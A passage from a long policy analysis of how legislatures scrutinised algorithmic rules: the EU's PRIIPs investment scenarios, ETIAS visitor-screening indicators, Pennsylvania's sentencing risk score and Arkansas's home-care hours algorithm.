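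For products with more complicated payoffs, the firm runs at least 10,000 simulations, each drawing at random from past returns. The rules required firms to correct for the past average when calculating the product's risk score from these simulations, but to use the past average for the performance scenarios. The drafters therefore had a way to remove the problem but did not use it in the part of the sheet that savers were most likely to read.

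### How the committee learned of the flaw

The EU's three financial supervisory agencies wrote the original proposals, and the Commission adopted them on 30 June 2016, after months of industry complaints about the draft. Klarenberg (2016) reports in *PRIIPS* that eight fund firms, including BlackRock and Schroders, wrote to the Commission in June that the proposals would "not help consumers". The European Fund and Asset Management Association also found misleading results when it did its own analysis.

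The clearest test came from Sven Giegold, a German Green on the committee, who applied the formula to a number of real assets and funds and compared the results with their actual performance over the previous two decades. According to Klarenberg, Giegold found that the formula consistently projected a profit where investors had made a loss. The test needed only public prices and the text of the annexes, but nobody did this kind of checking for the British business-rates formula. Giegold linked to a graph and a written explanation of the error in *Premiere in financial services* so that other people could follow it.

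In early September the economic affairs committee questioned the Commission and one of the supervisory agencies before voting. The European Parliament's *ECON committee unanimously rejects Commission’s investor protection proposals* describes the exchange. Gabriel Bernardino, chair of the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, defended the rules as a "balanced technical compromise". Roberto Gualtieri, the committee's chair, replied that "a compromise should be a working compromise". Pervenche Berès, who was in charge of the file, complained that the Commission had played "a game of hide and seek" with members and published the standards without consulting Parliament. The committee then voted 55 to 0, with 3 abstentions, to recommend rejecting them.

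Berès's complaint is relevant to the theory that a veto works mainly through private bargaining. The committee held regular scrutiny sessions, and Giegold confirms that its members were in contact with the Commission and the supervisors throughout, yet the Commission still adopted a formula that most members considered misleading. Giegold called the vote the Commission's "comeuppance" for ignoring Parliament on earlier technical rules. If he was right, the threat of a veto had become somewhat less effective because Parliament had never vetoed rules of this type.

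The full Parliament objected on 14 September, by 602 votes to 4 with 12 abstentions. The main reason, according to the European Parliament's *Presentation, content, review and revision of key information documents* (2016), was that even the adverse scenario did not show that investors could lose money on some products that had regularly made losses over their recommended minimum holding period. Members asked the Commission for a new act and a delay to the law itself.

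Many governments also had doubts about the formula, but they might not have stopped it on their own. According to the Council of the European Union's *Objection by the European Parliament to the delegated act* (2016), the Council had extended its two-month objection period by a month, to 30 September, and 19 of the 28 governments had said they intended to object. They represented 59.49 per cent of the EU's population, short of the 65 per cent required for the Council to object.

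### The revised formula needed correcting again

Sellers were due to start using the sheets on 31 December 2016. The Commission was willing to let the law take effect without the technical standards, but Parliament voted to postpone it by 12 months. The European Parliament's *Key information documents for packaged retail and insurance-based investment products (PRIIPs)* (2016) records the vote as 561 to 9, with 75 abstentions.

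The Commission adopted a revised act on 8 March 2017, and Parliament accepted it on 4 April through an early declaration that it had no objection. The European Parliament's *Key information documents for packaged retail and insurance-based investment products (PRIIPs)* (2017) lists the changes. The Commission clarified the rules for products that offer a choice of investments and specified which products needed a warning that they were hard to understand. It also added a fourth scenario, a "stress scenario", to show what severe conditions could do. The rejected version had required an extra scenario of this kind only where the unfavourable one did not cover such effects adequately.

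The stress scenario answered part of Parliament's complaint, since buyers would now see a much worse outcome on the same page. But the other three scenarios still relied on the last five years. *Fixing the PRIIP Key Information Document*, by the fund manager Schroders, notes that after a period of very strong performance even the unfavourable scenario could be strongly positive. Deloitte's *PRIIPs* describes a fund with four good years and one bad one, whose unfavourable scenario showed a gain. The investor group BETTER FINANCE worked out what one fund's sheet would have shown at the end of 2013 and compared it with the later results. Its *PRIIPs Position Paper* concluded that the scenarios "are always wrong". One fund and one starting date cannot establish "always", but the method was right, and members could have asked for the same comparison before they accepted the revision.

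The supervisors began a targeted review in 2018, the year the sheets came into use. In a consultation the following year, the European Supervisory Authorities (2019) considered basing the projections on dividends or replacing them with purely illustrative scenarios. Consumer testing followed, and the supervisors issued a draft final report in June 2020 (European Supervisory Authorities, 2020). In September 2021 the Commission replaced the method through *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2268* (European Commission, 2021). In the regulation's first recital, the Commission explains that savers need appropriate information whatever the state of the markets, particularly after markets have done well for a long time. Giegold had made much the same point five years earlier.

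For most funds, the new method uses the worst result over at least the past ten years as the unfavourable scenario, according to Investment Week's *PRIIPs*. A sheet from the fund manager DWS, with scenarios dated 31 May 2026, uses the worst, average and best performance over 12 years. The scenarios still rely on past performance, but one bad stretch is now enough to set the unfavourable figure, whereas good years could offset it under the old formula.

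Parliament's veto therefore delayed a misleading formula by a year and improved the sheet, but left most of the error in place. A second rejection would have been much harder than the first because the postponed law was due to apply in less than nine months and firms needed the final rules to prepare.

### What Parliament saw of the border rules

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System, or ETIAS, will screen visitors who do not need a visa, such as Americans and Britons, before they travel to any of 30 European countries. Applicants will pay €20 and give details including their age, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. ETIAS will check these details against police and border databases and a watchlist. It will also apply screening rules to find people who resemble groups associated with security, illegal immigration or epidemic risks. The law calls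 these rules "an algorithm enabling profiling".

If no check produces a match, the system issues the authorisation automatically. If one does, staff at the EU border agency Frontex verify the match, and officials in a member state then decide whether to grant the authorisation. The screening rules therefore cannot by themselves cause a refusal, but they determine who is approved instantly and who has to wait while officials examine the case.

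Different bodies decide different parts of the rules. The table follows legal scholar Amanda Musco Eklund's *Frontex and ‘Algorithmic Discretion’ (Part I)* (Verfassungsblog, 2022).

| Layer | What it settles | Who decides | Parliament's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETIAS Regulation, 2018 | The aims, the types of data and general limits | Parliament and Council | Amend, approve or reject |
| Delegated decision, 2021 | How to analyse statistics and reports to find risky groups | Commission | Veto within the time limit |
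| Implementing act | The specific risks | Commission | A resolution that does not bind the Commission |
| Risk indicators | The combinations of characteristics that trigger a match | ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex | None |
| Software | How the system compares applicants with the indicators | eu-LISA, the EU's agency for large IT systems | None |

Parliament examined the first layer properly. The civil liberties committee commissioned a study of whether the system was necessary and how it would affect fundamental rights (Derave, Genicot and Hetmanska, 2022, *The Risks of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). Parliament approved the regulation in July 2018. The law requires the indicators to be targeted, proportionate and non-discriminatory, but as Musco Eklund points out, it does not specify how the system should weigh one characteristic against another.

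The delegated decision of 23 November 2021, set out in the European Parliament's *Further defining security, illegal immigration or high epidemic risks* (2021), was the only later layer of rules that Parliament could veto. It requires the Central Unit to estimate how many visitors overstay or are refused entry, find the groups with "abnormal rates" of either, and work out which characteristics those groups share. Member states must supply evidence about security threats and about groups with abnormal rates of overstaying, and review it every six months. Health bodies must describe the groups linked to epidemic risks in enough detail to identify their characteristics.

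These are instructions for finding risky groups, and they leave the most important choices open. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of all visitors overstay, but 2 per cent of men in their twenties from a certain city do. That is four times the average rate, but 98 per cent of these men still go home on time, so a system that flagged all of them would delay 49 honest travellers for each overstayer it caught. Somebody has to decide whether four times the average counts as abnormal and whether 49 to one is acceptable. Parliament's summary of the decision gives no figure for either.

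The civil liberties committee was responsible for the file, but Parltrack's record of the procedure names no rapporteur (the member who would normally lead on it) and lists no debate or objection. The act entered into force. Members or their staff may have discussed it informally, but the record contains no sign that they tested it. Derave and colleagues noted that the decision was still not officially published in March 2022, although the Commission had put it in its online document register.

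Parliament paid even less attention to the layer below, because it takes the form of implementing acts. The European Parliament's *Rule 115* lets a committee propose a resolution stating that a draft implementing act exceeds the Commission's powers or conflicts with EU law. The Commission must consider the resolution but, as EU Reporter explains, need not comply with it.

Outside researchers have also been unable to learn how the screening would work. Musco Eklund, like Derave and colleagues, asked the EU agencies for documents, but the agencies refused, citing public security and decisions still in progress. It is reasonable to keep the indicators from applicants, who could otherwise adjust their answers to avoid them. But this would not prevent a few members with security clearance from reading them in confidence.

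### Where ETIAS stands in late 2026

ETIAS has not yet screened any travellers. In July 2026, Price (2026) reported a delay until 2027 in *Travelers Get a Reprieve as Europe Pushes Back Its ETIAS Entry Requirement*. A month later, Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) described the postponement as indefinite. *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely* (Corry, 2026) attributed it to technical failures in the Entry/Exit System, a separate database that records border crossings. By mid-October ETIAS still had no launch date, and Rowland (2026) considered a start in 2026 unlikely in *ETIAS*.

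Meanwhile, an argument about discrimination has reached the layers on which nobody votes. According to Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, guidance from the system's fundamental rights board lists nationality and country or city of residence among its examples of prohibited indicators, because they can stand in for race or ethnic origin. The board gives the example of an applicant from Detroit, where about 80 per cent of residents are African American. Yet the 2018 law allows the screening rules to use nationality and residence. How far Frontex may rely on them, perhaps in combination with age or occupation, will largely determine whom the system singles out. The board can only advise, and the Central Unit will decide when it writes the indicators.

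It is also unclear whether the screening will use machine learning. In a 2022 case about airline passenger data, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that authorities could not use self-learning software that can change its own assessment criteria without human review. Derave and colleagues had argued that ETIAS was likely to use machine learning, and Statewatch reports that eu-LISA has since said it would permit AI in the system. The EU's AI Act exempts such border systems until the end of 2030, but only if they are in operation before 2 August 2027. If the delays continue past that date, ETIAS could lose the exemption.

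Parliament receives progress reports. In one published on 31 March 2026, Frontex warned of a growing risk that the system's data protection impact assessment would not be ready, and blamed the Commission for leaving many legal questions unresolved. But members' time to object to the delegated decision ran out long ago, so they would have to act on the warning in other ways, such as putting political pressure on the Commission or asking it to propose a change to the law.

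### Why the same veto had different results

The investment formula had well-organised opponents. Fund managers and savers' representatives both attacked it, and the fund managers' association (EFAMA, 2016) and Insurance Europe (quoted in EUbusiness, 2016) welcomed its rejection on the day of the vote. ETIAS will screen foreigners who can't vote in European elections, and their defenders were a small number of academics and campaigners. This difference must have mattered, since Parliament has few staff and its members depend on outsiders to tell them which acts deserve attention. But it can't be the whole explanation. About 170 of the 545 acts in Kaeding's count concerned monetary affairs, a field full of well-funded lobbies, and Parliament blocked hardly any of them. The civil liberties committee was also able to use the veto, since it shared responsibility for one of the six successful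 objections, to a list of high-risk countries.

Delay would also have done little harm in the investment case, and many firms wanted it. Klarenberg cites a survey of about 60 financial companies, 85 per cent of which named the short preparation time as a primary concern. Some of the 602 votes may have been more about the timetable than the mathematics. An objection to the ETIAS decision would have held up software development, which could begin only once the rules were in place. With hindsight, this would have mattered little, because the project has since slipped by years for other reasons. Members could not have known that in 2021, but nothing in the procedural record suggests that they considered a delay at all.

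Giegold's comparison probably did more than either of these to produce a nearly unanimous vote. Members who disagreed about how to regulate finance could all see that a sheet promising a profit was wrong if the product had lost money. The supervisor defended the rules as a balanced compromise, which did not address this problem. In the 2024 nanomaterials vote, members could similarly compare the Commission's 50 per cent with the 10 per cent suggested by the EU's food safety experts, but that vote was much closer.

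No member could have made such a comparison for ETIAS, because the text before Parliament contained no indicators to test. The two cases differ in three ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause, but this difference seems the most important because it also helps explain why so few people opposed the decision. It is hard for critics to organise against a rule that has not been written, and nobody can point to an applicant it treats badly. Parliament had largely created this situation in 2018, when it agreed to a law that left the indicators to Frontex. It could have required the Commission to submit them as a delegated act, with a confidential annex if necessary. In 2021 it could still have objected that the decision left too much open, since a veto needs no particular legal ground, but someone on the committee would have had to notice that the indicators were missing.

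## Pennsylvania's legislature and the sentencing risk score

Pennsylvania's sentencing risk score is a points table that estimates how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. Unlike the members of the European Parliament who dealt with ETIAS, the state's legislators could read every number in the rule before it took effect. A state commission published five proposed versions between 2015 and 2019, held public hearings on each, and adopted a revised form of the fifth. The legislature then had 90 days to reject it.

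### The mandate and the veto

In 2010 lawmakers wanted judges to send fewer low-risk people to prison. They ordered the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, which writes the state's sentencing guidelines, to adopt a risk assessment instrument. The original wording, in Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument* (2016), defines the instrument only as an "empirically based worksheet" of factors relevant to predicting reoffending. Lawmakers left the commission to choose the factors, weights and thresholds.

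Under Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Publication of guidelines for sentencing, resentencing and parole, risk assessment instrument* (2025), the commission must publish each proposal in the Pennsylvania Bulletin, the state's official gazette, and hold hearings 30 to 60 days later. It also publishes the version it adopts, which takes effect after 90 days unless the General Assembly rejects it. Legislators can't amend the instrument, only reject all of it. Rejection requires a resolution passed by both chambers, which the governor can veto. Rejection is therefore harder than under the British negative procedure, where either House can reject a measure alone. The instrument can take effect without anyone voting for it, whereas in Arkansas a committee voted in favour of a home-care algorithm.

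Legislators also sit on the commission, which is an agency of the General Assembly. Its 11 voting members include two senators, two representatives and four judges, according to the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 501* (2019).

### How the score works

Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions* lists seven factors for the risk score: age, sex, the number of earlier convictions, the types of offence in those convictions, the type of the current offence, whether there are several current convictions, and any juvenile record. Software adds the points for each factor. The total runs from 0 to 18 (Pruss, 2023, *Ghosting the Machine*). A score below 5 is low risk, 5 to 11 is typical, and 12 or more is high risk.

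People under 21 get 5 points for their age and people over 49 get none. Men get 1 point for their sex and women none. The table shows four defendants, with invented totals for the five factors that concern their offences.

| Defendant | Points for age and sex | Score if offences add 3 | Score if offences add 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man aged 20 | 6 | 9, typical | 12, high |
| Woman aged 20 | 5 | 8, typical | 11, typical |
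| Man aged 55 | 1 | 4, low | 7, typical |
| Woman aged 55 | 0 | 3, low | 6, typical |

A young man therefore starts with a third of the maximum score. Nobody under 21 can count as low risk, even with no earlier convictions, because the 5 points for age are enough to reach the typical band. This is odd for a tool meant to find people who could safely avoid prison. The harm is limited because court rules already require a judge to give a reason for sentencing someone under 21 without a background report.

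The judge never sees the score or the band. If the score is low or high, the sentencing form carries the note "Additional Information Recommended", which usually means a pre-sentence investigation, a report on the offence and the defendant's background. The judge may ignore the note, but Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards* require the judge to record whether the court received and considered any additional information. The commission reasons that a low-risk person may suit a lighter alternative and a high-risk person may need treatment as well as supervision.

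One judge told Pruss that the note might raise concern about how dangerous the defendant was. A judge who reads it that way will usually be mistaken. The commission puts about 18 per cent of offenders in the low band and 4 per cent in the high one, so roughly four in five people with the note are low risk.

### Accuracy, race and sex

At hearings in December 2018, many witnesses warned that the score would reinforce racial disparities, and critics attacked its accuracy. WITF's *Algorithm to reform criminal sentencing in Pa. faces deluge of criticism* (2018) reported that the score was correct for 85 per cent of the people it classified as low risk but only 52 per cent of those it classified as high risk. One witness called the second figure "a coin flip". The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing published the underlying numbers in *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019).

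| | Did not reoffend | Reoffended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted low risk | 19,431 | 3,507 | 22,938 |
| Predicted high risk | 10,967 | 11,947 | 22,914 |

The comparison with a coin is unfair because about 34 per cent of the people in the table reoffended, so labelling people "high risk" at random would be right 34 per cent of the time. The commission preferred to cite the score's sensitivity. Of the people who reoffended, the score had labelled 77 per cent high risk.

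But that figure can't apply to the instrument the commission adopted. The two rows are almost equal in size, so the table seems to divide everyone at the middle score, with no typical-risk band. In the adopted version, the high-risk band holds about 4 per cent of offenders. Even if all of them reoffended, they would make up only 12 per cent of reoffenders. The critics' 52 per cent has the same defect, and people in the top 4 per cent probably reoffend more often than that. Both sides were arguing about a cut-off that was not in the proposal. The published annexes gave the reoffending rate for each score, which would have been a better basis for the argument.

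The commission left race out of the score, along with county, which many witnesses regarded as a stand-in for race. It found that the score was about equally accurate across races and that, where accuracy differed, the score tended to underestimate the risk of Black offenders. This finding does not answer the witnesses' main objection, that criminal records reflect unequal policing in a state that imprisons Black people at nine times the rate of white people. The commission tested the score's predictions against later convictions, which begin with an arrest and may carry the same bias. Its findings also omit the share of each racial group that the score would flag.

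The point for being male raised a different problem. In the commission's data, 35 per cent of men and 26 per cent of women reoffended. If men lost their point and the thresholds dropped by one, men's results would stay the same, but women would face stricter thresholds. Using the thresholds in force at the time, the commission calculated that the share of women in the low-risk band would fall from 30.5 to 17.3 per cent, while the share in the high-risk band would rise from 7.9 to 14 per cent. It therefore kept the point. Sonja Starr, a law professor quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania’s proposed risk-assessment tool is racist, critics say*, replied that the US Constitution forbids treating the sexes differently even when statistics support it. More data would not settle that disagreement, but members could at least see the effects of each choice.

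### What the hearings changed

The third proposal, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2018), was far more intrusive than the final version. Judges would have received a summary of the defendant's risk and announced the risk category in open court.

| Version | Hearings | Main features or changes |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | 3 | Preliminary version, with questions about the factors and how to present results |
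| April 2017 | 5 | Revised proposal |
| April 2018 | 3 | Ten scales; rearrest counts as reoffending; judge sees a risk summary |
| November 2018 | 5 | One general scale and one for crimes against a person; reconviction replaces rearrest |
| July 2019 | 3 | General scale only; high-risk threshold rises from 10 to 12; judge sees only a note recommending a county risk assessment |
| Adopted September 2019 | None | Note recommends "additional information" instead |

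The commission switched from arrests to reconvictions in response to critics who argued that arrests were a poor measure of crime and reflected racial profiling. The state bar association suggested hiding the risk labels because it feared they would prejudice judges.

The commission also changed the score after a review by master's students at Carnegie Mellon University, which it requested in December 2018 and received in May 2019. The students recommended dropping the scale for crimes against a person, which produced too many false alarms, and the commission agreed. It rejected their advice to remove sex as a factor and to use the score only to identify low-risk people.

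The commission was reluctant to accept the proposed higher threshold for high risk. It had previously defined high risk as more than one standard deviation above the average score, which included about 16 per cent of offenders. It argued that a standard statistical rule avoided a "political/unsystematic process" of weighing false alarms against missed cases. This argument is mistaken because the standard-deviation rule also determines how many people the state wrongly labels, without anyone deciding that the number is acceptable. The commission eventually voted for a threshold of 12, knowing that it would cut the high-risk group to less than 5 per cent.

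In the most important late change, the commission dropped a step that relied on tools it had not designed. Under the July 2019 proposal, county probation offices would have assessed everyone flagged by the commission's published table, using whatever risk tool they already had. The Philadelphia office's tool was a "black box" whose weights outsiders could not see. ACLU of Pennsylvania, the state branch of a civil liberties group, credited public opposition for the change. In the adopted text, the commission also disavows using county tools at sentencing if they are opaque or were not designed for it, and using its own instrument to increase punishment.

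### The legislators on the commission

Opponents had someone to lobby because four commissioners were elected politicians. The commission had expected to adopt the third proposal on 14 June 2018. Senator Sharif Street (2018), a Philadelphia Democrat and one of the four, reported that campaigners had targeted them for more than a week. The commission did not adopt that proposal and published a new one in November. The campaign may not have been the only cause, since probation officers and academics also objected.

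By 2019 some commission members were tired of the debate. Todd Stephens, a Republican representative and the commission's vice-chair, told WITF that "at some point you keep relitigating the same issues". The September meeting was also the last before a membership change that would remove the governor's three appointees. Former senator Stewart Greenleaf, the Republican behind the 2010 act, urged members to adopt a tool only if it would significantly reduce imprisonment and racial disparities.

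The commission adopted the instrument on 5 September by seven votes to two (WITF, *New risk analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges*, 2019). Two legislators, Senator Sharif Street and Representative Joanna McClinton, voted against it. In a joint statement the next day, Street (2019) called the tool discriminatory and asked the General Assembly to repeal the mandate.

### What the General Assembly did in 90 days

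The contents list of the Pennsylvania Bulletin (2019) for 21 September shows the adopted instrument at page 5410. The General Assembly therefore had until 20 December to reject the instrument, but did not do so.

The repeal bills also failed. LegiScan's *PA SB474* (2019) shows that Street's bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in March 2019 and died there. All seven sponsors were Democrats, and Republicans controlled the legislature. Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1799* (2019), McClinton's equivalent, went to the House Judiciary Committee a week after the commission's vote and never became law. Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument* (2026) confirms that the mandate is still in force.

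The General Assembly extended the mandate during those 90 days. On 18 December, two days before the deadline, the governor signed Act 115, a large package on sentencing and probation that amended the section on the instrument's uses. For the Defense, a publication for defence lawyers, describes the act as building the newly approved tool into various stages of sentencing and supervision. Street was one of the bill's original sponsors, though most of the bill dealt with other matters.

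Rejecting the instrument would have disrupted very little. Nobody would have lost a payment, and judges would have gone on sentencing as before. Legislators had the complete table, the Carnegie Mellon review and years of testimony, and two of their colleagues had told them what was wrong, but they lacked a reason to act. The statute required no committee to hold a hearing or report on the instrument, and a member who opposed it had to win over both chambers and the governor before Christmas.

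### What judges did with the score

Courts began using the instrument on 1 July 2020. Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, and only two said they consulted it regularly. Neither could remember a case in which it had affected the decision to order a report. Several judges did not know where on the form the note appeared. One judge did not believe the instrument was in use in their county and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview.

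The sample is small, and only 17 per cent of the judges whom Pruss approached took part. But those who agreed were probably more interested in risk assessment than their colleagues, which makes their indifference more telling. The commission's own 2021 analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports and no effect on sentencing.

Part of the explanation is that the pandemic disrupted the training. But judges also had settled habits about when to order reports, and nearly half of those interviewed did not find the reports useful. A report can take 60 days or more, so ordering one could mean that a low-risk defendant due a short sentence waits longer in jail. Probation officers had warned of the extra work before adoption, and the state gave them no more money for it. In some counties the reports already include a fuller risk assessment by the probation office, and a few judges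 preferred that to the commission's tool.

Pruss argues that years of concessions had removed the parts that judges might have used. Some opponents saw this as a success. The Philadelphia organiser Hannah Sassaman called the final version "considerably less damaging" than its predecessors. The final version was still a poor result for nearly a decade of work. The Carnegie Mellon team had projected the tool's effects by assuming that judges would follow every recommendation. A few interviews like those Pruss did later would have shown how unlikely that was.

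The instrument may also be out of date. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing built it using data on people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, and its *Risk assessment* page lists no research after 2019.

### Where the real scrutiny took place

Nearly all of the scrutiny of the score happened in the commission. Its members had the scoring table, heard from the people it would affect and took account of an outside review. They changed the outcome measure, a threshold and the consequences of a flag. None of the changes to the British business-rates draft or the ETIAS decision came from such a process. Having legislators on the commission helped because it gave the public a way to put pressure on the people writing the rule, but legislators were a minority of the members, and the two who wanted no score at all lost the vote.

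The hearings also support the best argument for such a scheme, that a simple published score is easier to contest than unrecorded judgment. The judges in Pruss's study said they considered factors such as employment, drug use and signs of escalating violence, but nobody can look up how much weight a particular judge gives to each. Witnesses could attack the single point added for being male because it was published, and a defence lawyer can still work out a client's score by hand, although the sentencing form no longer shows it. The commission also cites research finding that judges tend to overestimate risk and are more accurate when they have statistical information. Stephens said that sentencing people on their crime and record alone, without looking into what drives their behaviour, was inhumane.

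These are good reasons to prefer this table to a secret one, but they don't show that Pennsylvania needed a table. The commission could not decide that question. Its staff told Pruss that the law required them to produce an instrument despite the criticism, so each round of hearings could only lead to another version. Only the General Assembly could lift the mandate, and its judiciary committees never sent a repeal bill to a vote. The 2010 act could have avoided this by letting the commission report that it had found no instrument worth adopting.

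## Arkansas legislators approve a home-care algorithm they had criticised

In September 2018 Arkansas legislators faced a harder choice than Pennsylvania's had, over a rule authorising an algorithm that set how many hours of home care disabled people received. Two committees heard from people whose care the algorithm had reduced, and recommended against the rule. Five days later another committee let it through without objection. By then 1,869 new enrollees were waiting for care, and the department in charge said it could not give them any until the rule was in place.

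### A committee's silence counts as approval

Arkansas legislators had long wanted to check agency rules before they took effect, but the state's courts had blocked them. According to the law firm Wright Lindsey Jennings, a court struck down an earlier review requirement because it let one branch of government exercise another's power. Courts elsewhere in the United States have also rejected committee vetoes. The legislators therefore proposed a constitutional amendment, which voters passed in 2014 with 59 per cent in favour, according to Ballotpedia's *Arkansas Legislative Approval of State Agency Rules Amendment, Issue 1 (2014)*. The amendment, whose text Vote Smart reproduces, allows the legislature to require by law that a legislative committee review and approve agency rules before they take effect. The legislature passed such a law the next year.

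The Arkansas Code's *Review and Approval of State Agency Rules* (2019) sets out the procedure. The Legislative Council, a panel of legislators that meets between sessions, sends each proposed rule to its rules subcommittee, which must let the public comment. Once the subcommittee finishes its review, the rule counts as approved unless a majority of the members present ask for a vote and a majority then vote against it. The full Council follows the same procedure, and the full House and Senate do not vote on the rule.

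In practice, the Arkansas procedure is close to the British negative procedure, since members consent by doing nothing. It is stronger in one respect, because an agency cannot bring an ordinary rule into force before the subcommittee has met and discussed it. But members may refuse a rule only if it conflicts with the law or with the legislature's intent, and they must state which. The statute gives them no power to amend rules. Specialist committees, such as health, can only offer their views.

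### How the algorithm set hours of care

ARChoices is part of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. In 2018 it paid carers to help about 8,800 disabled and elderly people in Arkansas with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. All of them had needs severe enough to qualify for a nursing home.

*ARChoices*, a guide by the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyers who represented recipients, describes how the state changed its method of setting home-care hours. Until 2013 a nurse asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours a person should have. The department then introduced a questionnaire of more than 280 questions, but nurses still decided the hours. From January 2016 a formula set them instead. A nurse scored the person on each task, generally from 0 for independent to 6 for totally dependent. Software combined these scores with diagnoses and treatments to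 place the person in one of 23 "resource utilization groups", each with a fixed number of weekly hours. The nurse could not override the result.

People under 65 had been able to get up to 56 hours a week, and older people up to 48. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, most recipients could now get fewer than 40, though people who depended on breathing machines or intravenous feeding could get more. The department found in May 2016 that 47 per cent of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. It had no figures on how many hours they lost or which groups lost most.

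The algorithm was a written formula, but it ran to 16 pages, and the director of the responsible division testified that he could not explain it and knew of nobody in the department who could. In a federal trial in 2016, the department's software and the founder of the grouping system reached different results for the same client. The department also admitted that it had lost the data it had used to set each group's hours. A legislator who worked through all 16 pages would still not have learned why a group received its number of hours.

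The case for replacing the nurses' judgment was reasonable, since two nurses might award different hours to people with the same needs. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says federal officials approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. Creating the programme also let the state clear a waiting list of 554 people. Cuts for some recipients may therefore have helped pay for care for others, but nobody had given legislators figures on that trade-off.

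### An emergency rule approved in three days

Seven recipients sued in January 2017. Their hours had fallen by 43 per cent on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. A court temporarily stopped the department from reducing their care, and the state Supreme Court upheld that order later that year. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department's public notice had not explained the nature and significance of the change. He barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had "properly promulgated" the rule, meaning adopted it through the required legal procedure.

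The department wrote an emergency rule containing the same method. An emergency rule needs no public notice and lasts at most 120 days, but the agency must explain why the rule is necessary, for example to prevent "imminent peril" to public health, safety or welfare. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports that a small executive subcommittee of the Legislative Council approved the rule on 17 May and that it took effect the next day.

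In *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood* (2019), Womack, writing for the majority, and Kemp, dissenting, disagreed about whether this was legitimate. Rose Naff, the official who had signed the statement of peril, testified on 23 May that she knew of no facts establishing the peril and of nobody in the department who did. Another official, Mark White, was not aware that the department had asked federal officials whether it could use a different method. Griffen called the emergency "manufactured", suspended the rule and found the department in contempt of court. If a subcommittee member had asked Naff for the facts six days earlier, the weakness of the statement would have been obvious before the rule took effect.

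In April 2019 the Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding by five votes to two. Womack's majority opinion held that the emergency procedure was a proper way to adopt a rule, and noted that the legislature, having voted for the rule, had found the department's explanation "meritorious". Under the Arkansas Code, however, legislative approval of a rule has no effect in court proceedings about it. The majority was deciding whether the department had disobeyed an order, and treated the validity of the emergency rule as moot. But it still gave weight to an approval based on claims that the responsible official could not support, which is some evidence for Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards's worry that a legislature's approval could make judges less willing to examine a system.

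### Two committees object and a third approves

With the emergency rule suspended, the department stopped assigning hours to new enrollees and reassessing existing ones. In June it finally asked federal officials about alternatives, and their answer supported its position. George Failla, a federal Medicaid official, wrote in an email quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that his agency had approved no other method and "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who had brought the case, replied that the state had slanted its question. He said that federal rules did not require an algorithm and that nurses had used their discretion until 2016.

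The department proposed a permanent rule on 6 July and held five public hearings. Meanwhile the backlog grew.

| | 11 June 2018 | 31 August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| New applicants or enrollees waiting for hours | 870 | 1,869 |
| Existing recipients overdue for reassessment | 1,360 | 2,411 |

The House and Senate health committees considered the rule together on 13 September. White conceded that there had "been issues" with the formula, but said that some people had entered institutions while waiting for their hours. Recipients and their lawyers described the formula's effects. Josh Miller, a Republican representative and ARChoices recipient who had lost hours under the algorithm, did not want to delay other people's care but would not support the method "because it sucks". Kim Hammer, also a Republican, proposed an unfavourable recommendation. He wanted to know how the algorithm had affected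 state spending, and whether it was "unfairly punishing" some recipients so that the state could serve more people. The committees adopted his proposal in a divided voice vote.

Hammer was also a chairman of the rules subcommittee, which met on 18 September and had the power to stop the rule. Luke Mattingly, who ran an agency for older people, told members that the cuts had been wrong but that for someone with no care at all, "30 hours still goes a long way". No member objected. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that Hammer declared the rule "reviewed and approved", then told the recipients present that the algorithm was "not the system we want". Its account of the meeting includes no answer to the questions he had asked five days earlier.

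The rule went to the full Legislative Council on 21 September, and the Arkansas Secretary of State's *Arkansas Administrative Rules* shows that the department filed it as final the same day. Griffen lifted his ban on 8 October. By then almost 2,400 applications were waiting and more than 2,800 recipients were overdue for reassessment, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

### Why refusal cost so much

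Given the choice before them, members were probably right to approve the rule. De Liban said the algorithm usually allowed about five hours of care a day. If all 1,869 people waiting had qualified for that much, each further day of the freeze would have denied them about 9,300 hours of care in total. Refusal would not have restored the hours that other recipients had lost, because federal officials had ruled out a return to nurses' discretion. It might also have put at risk the federal funding that covered about 70 per cent of the programme, because the department could not carry out the required annual reassessments.

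The department was largely responsible for that choice. A judge had found in February 2017 that the recipients were likely to win, and the department could have restarted the public notice then, while the algorithm was still in use for almost everyone. After the May ruling, it tried the emergency rule first and took 53 days to propose a permanent one. Its lawyers partly blamed Griffen for the delay, saying his comments in court had led them to shelve the permanent rule. Each week of delay added people to the queue and made it harder for legislators to refuse approval.

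An agency gains this kind of advantage whenever people depend on a service and the agency has prepared only one way to provide it, as happened on a smaller scale with the British business-rates draft. A committee in this position needs to know months in advance what will happen if it refuses approval, and it needs a second option ready to use.

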